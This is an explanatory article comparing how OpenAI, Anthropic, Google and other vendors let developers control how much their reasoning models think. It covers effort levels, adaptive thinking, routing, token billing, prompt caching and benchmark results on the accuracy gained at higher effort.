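Suppose a customer asks for the capital of Peru and then for the cause of a bug in a long program. With a budget of 10,000 tokens, the model can use up to about that many on either question, even if the bug needs more. With adaptive thinking, it may name the capital at once and write pages of reasoning about the bug. A router would send the first question to a fast model and the second to one that reasons. An effort level raises or lowers the amount of reasoning without setting an exact amount, so at any level the model should still reason more about the bug than about the capital.

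Adaptive thinking and routing can look the same to the user, but they fail in different ways. A router has to pick a model before that model has written anything, and it may send a hard question to a weaker model. An adaptive model that underestimates a task can still start reasoning later, for example after reading the result of a tool call.

Most vendors combine these controls. On current Claude models, the customer picks an effort level and the model then decides for each request whether to think. At a given effort level, OpenAI's and Google's models also reason less about easy requests than hard ones.

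### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records the addition of a `reasoning_effort` parameter for o1 on December 17, 2024, about three months after the model's announcement. It had three levels, low, medium and high, and OpenAI has since changed the scale several times:

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Adds minimal, below low |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Replaces minimal with none, and makes none the default |
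| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Adds xhigh, above high |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Makes medium the default |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Adds max, above xhigh |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Drops none |

The `minimal` level kept reasoning short, whereas `none` turns it off. *Class*, OpenAI's documentation for its Ruby library, gives `medium` as the default for models before GPT-5.1. A customer who had never set the parameter therefore lost reasoning by moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, which defaults to `none`, and would have regained it with GPT-5.5.

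OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, recommends the `none` level for voice applications and simple classification, `low` for drafting and customer support, `medium` for most coding agents and research, and `high` for complex debugging and planning. It recommends `xhigh` for very long tasks such as security reviews, but only when the customer's own tests show a clear benefit.

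The GPT-6 models do not all accept the same effort settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept `none`, and customers who used it should switch to `low`. GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI sells for faster and cheaper work, still accept `none`. GPT-6 Sol does too, although OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that GPT-6.1 Sol came out only a week later.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also began letting developers change the effort level partway through a conversation. The new level applies until the developer changes it again. For example, an application can raise effort while the model plans a piece of software and lower it for routine follow-up questions.

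### Anthropic

Anthropic began with token budgets. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an "extended thinking" mode in which the developer set a maximum number of reasoning tokens. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, is the oldest model that accepts an effort level. It also accepts a token budget, and Anthropic advises developers to choose the effort level first and then set a budget that suits the task.

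Every later model with effort levels uses adaptive thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that developers no longer set a thinking budget for these models. The model judges how complex each request is and decides whether reasoning would improve the answer. The effort level influences that decision:

- At low, Claude skips thinking for simple tasks and keeps it short otherwise.
- At medium, it thinks a moderate amount and may skip simple queries.
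- At high, it thinks on most requests that would benefit.
- At xhigh, it thinks more readily and at greater depth.
- At max, it thinks most readily and has no constraint on length.

No effort level guarantees that Claude will think on a given request. When it uses tools, Claude usually does most of its reasoning right after the user's message, and it may do none on later steps that only process a tool's output, even at the max level. It also tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer.

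Among Anthropic's Opus models, the max effort level is available from Opus 4.6 onward, and xhigh, the level just below it, from Opus 4.7 onward. A few models therefore have max but not xhigh.

Several current Claude models do not let developers turn thinking off. On Claude Opus 5.5, a request that tries to disable it returns an error at every effort level. Adaptive thinking is also always on for Claude Fable 5.2. These models may still answer some requests without thinking first.

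The rules for the smaller models are more complicated. Developers can disable thinking on Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below, but not at xhigh or max. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a `between_tools` setting that makes it respond without thinking first, which also works only at high effort or below.

Anthropic has brought back a kind of token budget for long tasks. This "task budget" covers everything an agent does on a task, including its tool calls. The budget is advisory. Hallie explains that the model has learned to start wrapping up as it nears the limit. The cutoff in s1, by contrast, is abrupt.

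### Google

Google moved from token budgets to levels in November 2025. For its Gemini 2.5 models, developers set a `thinking_budget`, which Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes as a soft limit, so the number of tokens the model actually uses can vary. The allowed range depends on the model:

| Model | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Can a budget of 0 turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 | 32,768 | No |
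| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 24,576 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 512 | 24,576 | Yes |

If the developer sets no budget, the model determines its own, up to 8,192 tokens. Even with a budget of 0, the visible answer may contain text that reads like reasoning.

*New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced a simpler parameter called `thinking_level`, which controls the maximum depth of the model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* describes the levels as relative allowances, not fixed numbers of tokens. A request to a Gemini 3 model that includes both a level and a budget returns an error.

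Many Gemini 3 models have four levels: minimal, low, medium and high. The minimal level comes as close as possible to no thinking. More recent models no longer have this level, and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists only low, medium and high for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of the company's guide to thinking, notes that no Gemini 4 model supports the minimal level. Gemini 4 Hydrogen adds xhigh as its top level, for the hardest work in mathematics, science and software engineering. Like Claude, a Gemini model may answer some requests without thinking, whatever level the developer has chosen.

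### xAI and the open-weight developers

xAI, the developer of Grok, took a less consistent path in 2025. Grok 3 mini accepted two effort levels, low and high. Grok 4, released later that year, always reasoned and rejected the parameter.

Developers that publish their models' parameters have tried most of the same controls. DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss have named levels, Qwen3 has a switch, and some of Nvidia's models have an optional token budget. Users of an open model can also edit the text that sets the level, which commercial vendors usually hide.

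### Settings on recent models

The table shows the settings that the three largest vendors documented for some of their main models as of November 2026. The levels for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Levels | Default | Can the developer turn reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
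| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | Only the thinking before a response, at high or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, at high or below |
| GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | not stated in OpenAI's guide | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes |
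| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low, medium, high, xhigh | high | No level for it |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | low, medium, high | medium | No level for it |
| Gemini 4 Argon | low, medium, high | medium | No level for it |

All three vendors have removed or restricted the lowest settings on their most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic still let customers turn reasoning off on some cheaper models, which may be used in applications that need an answer almost immediately. The vendors don't explain the change in their guides. One possible reason is that an adaptive model can skip reasoning on easy requests by itself, so an off switch saves less than it used to.

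Developers turn off reasoning in OpenAI's models by choosing the lowest effort setting, "none", whereas Anthropic makes thinking and effort separate parameters, so a developer can turn off Haiku 5.5's thinking and still request high effort.

### What changes with the level

Effort is a separate parameter because it affects more than reasoning. Anthropic explains that it applies to everything Claude writes, including explanations and tool calls. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer tool calls, combines several operations into one, starts work without announcing a plan and confirms the result briefly. At higher levels, it may make more calls, explain its plan first, summarize its changes in detail and put more comments in its code.

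In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the effort level also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how much it does before checking in with the user. According to Hallie, at low effort Claude tends to ask for missing context rather than use tokens to look for it.

When asked to fix a failing test at low effort, Claude might open the file named in the error message, change one line and report that it is done. At high effort, it might list several possible causes and read the other files that use the same function before changing anything, then run the full set of tests. Hallie shows a case in which the high-effort path took about seven times as many tokens as the low-effort one.

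A model set to high effort doesn't have to use all the tokens available to it. If Claude plans to investigate three possible causes of a bug and the first is right, it will usually skip the other two. Hallie adds that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective.

The extra work may matter more than the extra thinking. A model can't determine the contents of an unread file by reasoning alone, and running the tests can reveal a mistake that rereading the code would not. Anthropic warns that in long agent tasks, Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to skip a search, leave out a check or stop early.

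This affects the choice between raising the effort level and switching to a larger model. Hallie suggests asking whether Claude's mistake came from too little effort or too little knowledge. If Claude skipped a file or did not run the tests, a higher effort level should help. If it had all the relevant information, clearly worked through the problem and was still wrong, the user needs a more capable model. Hallie compares Opus at low effort to five minutes with an expert, and Sonnet at high effort to an afternoon with a good generalist. The user should first check whether the prompt was too vague, since neither change can supply missing instructions.

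Effort affects the length of the final reply less than Anthropic's general description suggests. The setting applies to all of Claude's output, but according to Anthropic's advice for Fable 5.2, it barely changes reply length on that model. Lowering effort on Opus 5 does not reliably shorten replies either. Someone who wants a shorter reply from these models should ask for one in the prompt.

OpenAI and Google describe their controls more narrowly. OpenAI says that effort guides how much the model thinks, and Google describes its levels in terms of the depth of reasoning or the number of reasoning tokens. The difference may be smaller in practice, because a model that reasons for longer has more chances to start another search or test. A control over reasoning can therefore also change how often the model uses tools.

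### Why the same label means different things

Effort levels have no unit, so the same name can mean different things on different models. "High" is the top level on Gemini 4 Carbon, the third of five on Claude, and the middle of three on DeepSeek's service. Even if two companies had the same list of levels, the levels might not be equivalent, because each company would have trained its own models to respond to them.

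Software that works with several vendors has to translate between their effort scales, and the translation can be crude. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes requests to different vendors' models. For the Gemini 3 family, the gateway's shared effort setting maps low to low and every other level to high. A developer who asks for medium therefore gets high, even if the model supports medium. To get medium, the developer has to use Google's parameter directly.

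The same model can also have different controls depending on the interface. Google Cloud rejects thinking levels for Gemini 2.5 models, but Google's guide to the Interactions API lists low, medium and high levels for them.

Labels don't keep their meaning within one company either. Anthropic gives several examples:

- Sonnet 5.5's levels have a different calibration from Sonnet 5's, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking.
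- Sonnet 5 at medium effort is comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high.
- Fable 5 at its lower levels often does better than earlier models at xhigh.
- Opus 4.7 follows the levels more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially low and medium.

When a vendor releases a new model, it has to decide what an effort setting such as "medium" should hold constant. Suppose the new model can match the old one's accuracy with half as many tokens. The vendor could reasonably keep either the old token count, which gives customers better answers at about the same length, or the old accuracy, which gives them equally good answers for half the tokens.

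The amount of thinking at a given effort level has not always stayed the same from one Anthropic model to the next. In Anthropic's tests, according to Hallie, Opus 4.8 at its default level gave better results than Opus 4.7 at its default while using about as many tokens. With Sonnet 5.5, however, the amount of thinking at each level changed.

Differing defaults make models even harder to compare. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an application that never sets a level runs one level lower after the upgrade. Google Cloud lists medium as the default for Gemini 4 Carbon but high for its cybersecurity version. A test that leaves every model at its default may compare one model at medium with another at high.

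Hallie describes the default as the level at which Claude uses about as many tokens as most people would want it to use on a task. A particular application may have different needs. For programming agents, Anthropic suggests starting at xhigh on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but at high, the default, on Opus 5.

For these reasons, Anthropic recommends a new "effort sweep" when customers move to models such as Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5. The customer runs a set of typical tasks at each effort level, compares the quality, cost and speed of the results, and chooses the cheapest level that gives good enough results. OpenAI similarly advises customers who used minimal on an older model to start with low on GPT-6 and compare the results on representative tasks.

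When a published comparison shows one model beating another at "high", the gap may reflect a difference in how much the two models reason at that level. Comparisons are more informative if they match the models on cost or number of tokens, or show each model's results at all of its levels.

### Asking for more or less thinking in the prompt

The wording of a prompt can also change how much a model thinks, as "Let's think step by step" did with earlier models. Reasoning models write out their reasoning by default, so an instruction in the prompt mainly makes them more or less likely to think on a given request.

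Anthropic describes two places to put such an instruction, the system prompt and an individual message. An instruction in the system prompt applies to the whole conversation. For example, a developer can write that thinking adds delay and that Claude should use it only when it will meaningfully improve the answer. In an individual message, "Please think hard before responding" encourages Claude to think about that message, while "Answer directly without deliberating" discourages it. An application could add the first phrase when the model has to plan and the second when it only has to confirm a routine step.

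Anthropic advises developers to set the effort level first and adjust the prompt's wording only if Claude still thinks too much or too little. For example, if Opus 4.7 reasons too shallowly about a complex problem, Anthropic recommends raising the level. A developer who has to keep effort low to get fast answers can instead tell the model that the task needs several steps of reasoning.

These instructions are less dependable than the parameter. Their effect can depend on the exact wording, so a more direct version may work where another failed. The phrase that discourages thinking does not work reliably on Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. In Anthropic's tests, it didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. For these two models, Anthropic recommends changing the effort level for individual messages instead.

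Anthropic does not say why the phrase fails. These models may have learned to follow the effort level so strongly that a short remark in a message does not override it.

Anthropic therefore suggests testing any such wording before relying on it. Developers can run the same sample of requests with and without the instruction and compare how often Claude thinks, how many tokens it uses, how long it takes and how good the answers are. They can easily check how often Claude thinks because a response contains a thinking block only if Claude thought.

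OpenAI's more general advice is to tell a reasoning model the goal, the constraints and what the output should look like, without prescribing every step. For long tasks, it also recommends specifying what counts as finished and how the model should check its work. OpenAI calls effort a "tuning knob" and advises against using it as the main way to fix poor results. Developers whose applications must show something quickly can ask the model for a short introduction before deeper reasoning.

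### ChatGPT's router and other consumer settings

Chat app users usually see fewer controls than developers do, and with GPT-5, OpenAI tried to remove most of the controls ChatGPT users had. According to 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and several reasoning models as ChatGPT's default on August 7, 2025. Its defining feature was automatic routing, which let ChatGPT answer quickly or reason more deeply depending on the request.

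A router can help people who don't know that a reasoning mode exists or when to use it. But they can't easily tell whether a poor answer reflects the limits of the best model or a mistake by the router.

The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the router had been out of order for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Many users objected to losing older models they liked. Within about a week, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers and added a menu with the options Auto, Fast and Thinking. Auto kept the router, and the other two let users choose for themselves.

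The router was part of ChatGPT. Developers who used GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface chose among three sizes of the model and set the effort level themselves.

In September 2025, OpenAI also let paying ChatGPT users choose how long the Thinking option reasoned. Plus subscribers could pick Standard or Extended, and subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan could also pick Light or Heavy. These are effort levels under other names, but users can't tell from the names alone which levels in the programming interface they correspond to.

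Claude Code lets users set the model and the effort level separately. Hallie recommends treating effort as a general preference for speed or thoroughness and leaving it at the default for most work.

OpenAI uses the word "fast" in more than one sense. In ChatGPT's menu, Fast meant an answer with little or no reasoning. In the programming interface, Fast mode and the newer Ultrafast mode are service tiers that generate tokens more quickly. They are separate from the effort level, so a developer can combine Fast mode with high effort.

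### Pro models and pro mode

OpenAI also sells Pro versions of some models, which use more computation than an ordinary request at the top effort level. It released o1-pro to developers in March 2025, describing it as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to answer hard problems". It then released o3-pro in June, GPT-5 Pro in October, and later Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

Choosing a pro model is different from raising the effort level. Higher effort makes a model think for longer in a single turn, whereas o1-pro used additional techniques. One possibility is to have the model attempt a problem several times and combine the answers, as DeepSeek did when it took R1-Zero's most common answer.

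At first, OpenAI's pro models were separate products, and GPT-5 Pro supported only high effort. With GPT-5.6, in July 2026, OpenAI turned pro into a mode of the ordinary model, which developers set separately from effort. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many vendors' models, lists the mode as a parameter with two values, standard and pro.

ChatGPT users on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans can use GPT-6 Astra Pro, according to 9to5Mac. On Enterprise plans, an administrator first has to enable Astra, which was off by default at launch.

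## How reasoning tokens are billed, cached and cut off

Vendors charge for language models by the token, with a higher rate for output (the text the model writes) than for input (the text the customer sends). They bill reasoning tokens as output. Anthropic returns a usage record with each response, which counts the tokens. Its sample record shows 25 input tokens and 348 output tokens. The model used 312 of the output tokens for thinking, which leaves about 36 for the answer.

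Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). At those rates, the request costs about seven-tenths of a cent, and thinking accounts for 88% of it:

| Part of the request | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 25 | $0.00010 |
| Thinking | 312 | $0.00624 |
| Answer | 36 | $0.00072 |
| Total | 373 | $0.00706 |

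The customer pays for all 312 thinking tokens without seeing them. Depending on a display setting, Anthropic returns either a summary of the thinking or nothing, and it doesn't charge for the summary. Customers therefore can't check the bill by counting the text they receive, and have to rely on the usage record.

OpenAI also bills hidden reasoning as output. In a sample record from OpenAI, 1,024 of 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. In pro mode, OpenAI charges the model's ordinary rates for all the work that went into the final answer.

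Customers may pay for the same reasoning again later in a conversation. A model has no memory between requests, so each new request includes the earlier conversation, and Anthropic charges for any earlier thinking in it as input. Some Claude models keep the thinking from every turn by default, and others keep only the last turn's. OpenAI's models dropped reasoning from earlier turns by default until GPT-5.6, which keeps it.

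### How much of the bill is reasoning

The sample record is fairly typical of single questions. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning tokens accounted for a median of 94.7% of the cost across a range of benchmark runs. The share tends to rise with effort. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, it was 76.7% at high effort and 85.5% at xhigh.

Agents have a different cost structure because they send the growing conversation back to the model at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down the cost of programming tasks at the list prices of Kimi K3. Cached input is text that the vendor has already processed and charges less for:

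| | Tokens, low effort | Spending, low effort | Tokens, max effort | Spending, max effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% | 3.1% | 12.3% |
| Cached input | 89.9% | 26.8% | 94.4% | 37.6% |
| Output, including reasoning | 3.6% | 53.6% | 2.5% | 50.0% |

Output was a tiny share of the tokens but about half of the spending. Its share of spending was slightly lower at max effort, probably because the agent took more steps and reread the conversation more often. Extra effort on an agent task therefore increases the cost of input as well as output.

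### Why an effort level does not limit the cost

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget," and no software counts tokens against the effort level. At low effort, Claude can still think for a long time about a hard enough problem.

A separate parameter, called `max_tokens` at Anthropic and `max_output_tokens` at OpenAI, sets a hard cap on reasoning and visible text combined. Generation stops when the total reaches the cap. With a cap of 16,000 tokens, the output of one Opus 5.5 request can't cost more than $0.32 at any effort level.

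However, the cap applies to a single request, and an agent may send dozens for one task. Fifty requests with that cap could produce 800,000 output tokens, which would cost $16. Anthropic offers task budgets for this situation, but they are only advisory. In July 2026, OpenAI added hard monthly spending limits, which make further requests fail once an organization or project reaches its limit. These protect the customer's account but don't limit the cost of any particular task.

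### Paying for an answer that never appears

A hard cap can cut a response off while the model is still reasoning. The customer then pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible answer. A commercial cap only stops the text, whereas budget forcing in s1 makes the model answer.

OpenAI's guide includes sample code for detecting responses cut off by the token limit. The code asks the model for a short script at medium effort, with a cap of 300 tokens. If the response is marked "incomplete" and contains no text, the program reports that the model ran out of tokens during reasoning. A response that used 1,024 reasoning tokens, like the one in OpenAI's sample record, would hit this cap before reaching its answer.

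The customer can try again with a higher cap, but the new request starts over. Suppose Opus 5.5 uses up a cap of 4,096 tokens on reasoning, and a second attempt finishes in 10,000. The output costs about $0.08 for the first attempt and $0.20 for the second, so the failed attempt adds about 40% to the output cost of the answer.

OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on a problem. It recommends that developers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting, then adjust that number once they know how many tokens their prompts use. Customers pay only for the tokens the model generates, so a high cap does not by itself increase the bill. At GPT-6.1 Sol's output price of $10 per million tokens, a response that used all 25,000 would cost $0.25.

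Anthropic suggests higher caps for demanding work. For Opus 5 at xhigh or max effort, it suggests starting at 64,000 tokens. For programming agents on Sonnet 5.5, it suggests 128,000, the model's maximum. It also warns that a cap chosen for responses without thinking is often too small once a model starts to think. This problem can appear when an application upgrades to a model that thinks by default, such as Haiku 5.5, and keeps its old cap.

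When a response gets cut off, Anthropic suggests raising the cap if the problem needed the reasoning. If the model was overthinking, it suggests lowering the effort level, which leaves more room for the answer.

### Changing effort in a cached conversation

Before a model answers, it processes the whole prompt into internal numbers. Prompt caching saves those numbers so that a later request beginning with exactly the same text can reuse them. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists ordinary input on Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens, writing new text to the cache at $5, and reading cached text at $0.20.

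Changing the effort level can make the cached computation unusable. The effort setting goes into the prompt ahead of the customer's own content (Martin, 2026, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*), and a change there affects how the model processes everything that follows.

Anthropic demonstrates this with three requests about the opening of a novel. The first two use Opus 5.5's default level, medium, and the third uses low:

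| Request | Effort | Tokens written to the cache | Tokens read from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | medium | 3,546 | 0 |
| 2 | medium | 0 | 3,546 |
| 3 | low | 3,546 | 0 |

Writing the 3,546 tokens to the cache again cost about 1.8 cents, whereas reading them would have cost less than a tenth of a cent. The rewrite raised the price of the third request from about 4.1 cents to 5.8 cents. Low effort would have had to save about 850 output tokens to make up the difference.

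In a long conversation, the penalty is much larger. With 200,000 tokens in the cache, rewriting them costs $1.00 and reading them costs $0.04, so the lower effort level would have to save 48,000 output tokens to break even. A developer who lowers effort for a simple follow-up question could easily pay more.

Both companies now let developers avoid this by putting the new level at the point in the conversation where it takes effect. The earlier text stays the same, so the cache still works. With Anthropic's models, the developer adds a system message with the new level among the ordinary messages. This feature is in beta and works on recent models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, but it doesn't work on Haiku 5.5 when the developer has turned off thinking.

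In OpenAI's version, the developer inserts an item called `configuration_update` before the next user message and leaves the request's effort level unchanged. The response still lists the original level, so a developer who logs only that field will record the wrong level. The feature isn't available in pro mode.

On older models, Anthropic recommends choosing one effort level at the start of a conversation and keeping it. Martin adds that a good time to change the level is when the software replaces a long conversation with a summary, because most of the cache has to be rewritten then anyway.

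### When the more expensive model costs less

The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens. Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, for both input and output. Suppose Sonnet at high effort writes 60,000 tokens to fix a difficult bug, and Fable at low effort writes 12,000. The output costs $0.60 with Sonnet and $0.48 with Fable. The gap widens if Sonnet's first fix fails and the user has to run Sonnet again.

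Hallie expects this pattern on difficult, multi-step tasks, where a smaller model uses up tokens on repeated attempts. On routine tasks, both models usually succeed, and the larger one costs more because its tokens are more expensive and it may do extra checking.

Several measurements show that the price per token can be a poor guide to the price of a task:

- Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Sonnet. Opus cost 67% more per token but used 76% fewer tokens to reach the same result, so a task that cost $1 on Sonnet cost $0.40 on Opus.
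- MindsHub's *LLM Cost per Task* cites figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max charges $6 per million output tokens and GPT-6 Astra charges $50. But Qwen cost $10.02 per benchmark task and Astra, even at max effort, cost $6.24. Astra also scored much higher.
- On CursorBench, a programming benchmark, Martin reports that Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from cheaper cache reads, but Fable 5.1 would have cost about 40% less even at Fable 5's prices.

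These comparisons show that differences in token use can outweigh large differences in price, but none is a perfect test of a larger model at low effort against a smaller one at high effort. The CursorBench comparison is between a newer model and its predecessor, and in the Artificial Analysis figures the expensive model was at its highest effort level.

A cheap model sometimes stays cheap even at max effort. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points to another Artificial Analysis comparison, in which DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.028 per task at that setting. Kimi K3 at low effort cost about ten times as much and did no better.

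A smaller model was also the better choice in Martin's customer-support example. Opus 5 at low effort handled tickets with 98.9% accuracy for 2.6 cents each. Sonnet 5 at low effort cost only 1 cent per ticket, but its accuracy was 88.9% until Claude added some missing rules to the prompt, which raised it to 98.9%. On 14 tickets not used in this tuning, the Sonnet version scored 90.5%, compared with 78.6% for the original setup, which used Opus 4.8 at high effort and cost about five times as much. The sample is small, but the example shows why developers should try improving the prompt before they pay for a larger model.

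Failed attempts also cost money. *OckBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's models often used many tokens on problems they rarely solved. A fair comparison therefore divides total spending, including money spent on failed attempts, by the number of tasks completed.

### The lowered default in Claude Code

Claude subscribers have a usage limit instead of a bill for each request. Anthropic measures the limit in tokens, so higher effort uses it up faster. The default effort level Anthropic chooses therefore affects how quickly most subscribers reach their limits.

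In February 2026, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code with high effort as the default. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, some users then complained that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks, but it was much faster and made usage limits last longer. On March 4, Anthropic changed the default to medium and explained why in a message inside the program.

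Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, with notices at startup and a selector for the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. Fortune (2026) reported that Pro users could not change the default at the time in the Claude desktop app or in Cowork, another Anthropic product.

On April 7, Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff." Users had said they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower the effort themselves for simple tasks. The default effort became xhigh for Opus 4.7 and high for every other model.

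The lower default was one of three causes Anthropic identified. On March 26, it had released a change meant to delete old thinking once, when a user returned to a conversation after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting thinking on every later turn. Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier decisions, and the changing history caused repeated cache misses. Anthropic believes these misses explain why some users reached their limits unusually fast. The third cause was an instruction to write less, added on April 16, which lowered scores by 3% on one evaluation.

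Because the three problems overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much of the decline came from lower effort. But the new default is the most likely cause of the early complaints, since Anthropic began investigating them in early March, weeks before the other two changes. Willison (2026) concluded from Anthropic's account that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", although the models themselves had not changed.

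## How much accuracy higher effort buys, and where it stops helping

To measure how much higher effort helps, a tester has to give one model the same problems at different effort settings and change nothing else. DeepSeek published a test like this for V4.1-Flash, which learned to respond to an effort number in its prompt.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives results for settings from 25 to 100, all from the same parameters. Across eight reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 76.3%, for roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens. DeepSeek also tested the model on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands. The last column of the table shows what share of the failures at effort 25 disappeared at effort 100:

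| Benchmark | Effort 25 | Effort 100 | Gain in points | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | 67.1% | 76.3% | 9.2 | 28% |
| MathArena Apex | 25.3% | 65.6% | 40.3 | 54% |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.6% | 90.9% | 1.3 | 13% |
| DeepSWE | 66.0% | 74.2% | 8.2 | 24% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.4% | 90.6% | 8.2 | 47% |

MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, accounts for more than half of the average gain. Scores on the other seven benchmarks rose by less than 5 points on average, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose by 2.6. No score fell, and the model reached 100% on the 2026 AIME.

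According to DeepSeek, effort settings of 60 to 80 achieve most of the accuracy of the top setting, 100, with less than half the tokens. The final step to 100 makes agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improves them only slightly. DeepSeek therefore recommends its max level only for the hardest tasks.

### Dips in coding tasks

DeepSeek ran DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench in three scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and run it as an agent. In all six combinations, the model wrote more at each higher effort setting. Accuracy improved overall, but with plateaus and dips in most combinations. These results appear in an appendix, while the paper's main discussion describes accuracy on software engineering as rising steadily with effort.

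Some of the dips may be due to chance. When DeepSeek ran four versions of Claude Code at maximum effort, their DeepSWE scores ranged from 68.4% to 69.8%, so a one-point difference between neighboring effort settings means little.

How much accuracy higher effort adds also depends on the scaffold. On DeepSWE, accuracy rose least in Claude Code, where the model used comparatively few extra tokens. It rose most in DeepSeek's own minimal scaffold, which started with the lowest score and had the largest increase in tokens.

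At maximum effort, the DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% in a scaffold called OpenCode to 74.2% in one called mini-SWE. That 8.7-point difference is slightly larger than the 8.2 points gained in mini-SWE by raising effort from 25 to 100. If a coding agent does poorly, changing the software around the model might therefore help as much as paying for more reasoning.

### Independent tests of commercial models

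Artificial Analysis tests many commercial models on a composite benchmark called the Intelligence Index. The current version gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions (*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, Artificial Analysis, 2026). Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for a model to score well by having seen the answers in training.

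Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra at all five of its effort levels:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before an answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| high | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

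Raising effort from low to medium added 9 points and used about 8 million more tokens, while raising it from xhigh to max added 2 points and used 22 million more. The high setting achieved 12 of the 14 points gained between low and max, with less than half of max's tokens. V4.1-Flash showed a similar pattern at its middle settings.

For Astra, each doubling of tokens added fewer points as effort rose: about 11 between low and medium, 6 between medium and high, and 2 between high and max. On a logarithmic chart like those OpenAI published for o1, where a straight line means that every doubling adds the same number of points, Astra's scores would form a curve that flattens as effort increases.

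The average cost of a task rose from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at max, according to Artificial Analysis. In September 2026, using an older version of the index, it found that for every Astra level, no other model in the comparison scored higher for less money.

Changing the effort setting can matter as much as changing the model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the current index at its top effort setting, high, which is less than Astra scored at medium.

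Claude Fable 5.1's token use spans a wider range. In an early September test by Artificial Analysis, raising effort from low to max increased its output elevenfold, from 13.1 million to 143.7 million tokens, and its score from 58 to 66. The xhigh level scored 65 at $2.72 per task, and max cost $1.04 more per task for one more point. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis lists xhigh as Fable 5.1's best level, with a score of 50. The score is lower because that version is harder, so scores are comparable only within a version.

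Anthropic's advice for the newer Fable 5.2 fits these results. It says that high effort already provides most of the gain in capability, and that above it "gains are uneven and depend on the task." Anthropic recommends xhigh for the hardest long-running work, and only where the customer has measured a gain. It reserves max for testing the limit of a model's ability and for rare tasks where time and cost don't matter. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the model leads the current index with a score of 65 but takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54 per task.

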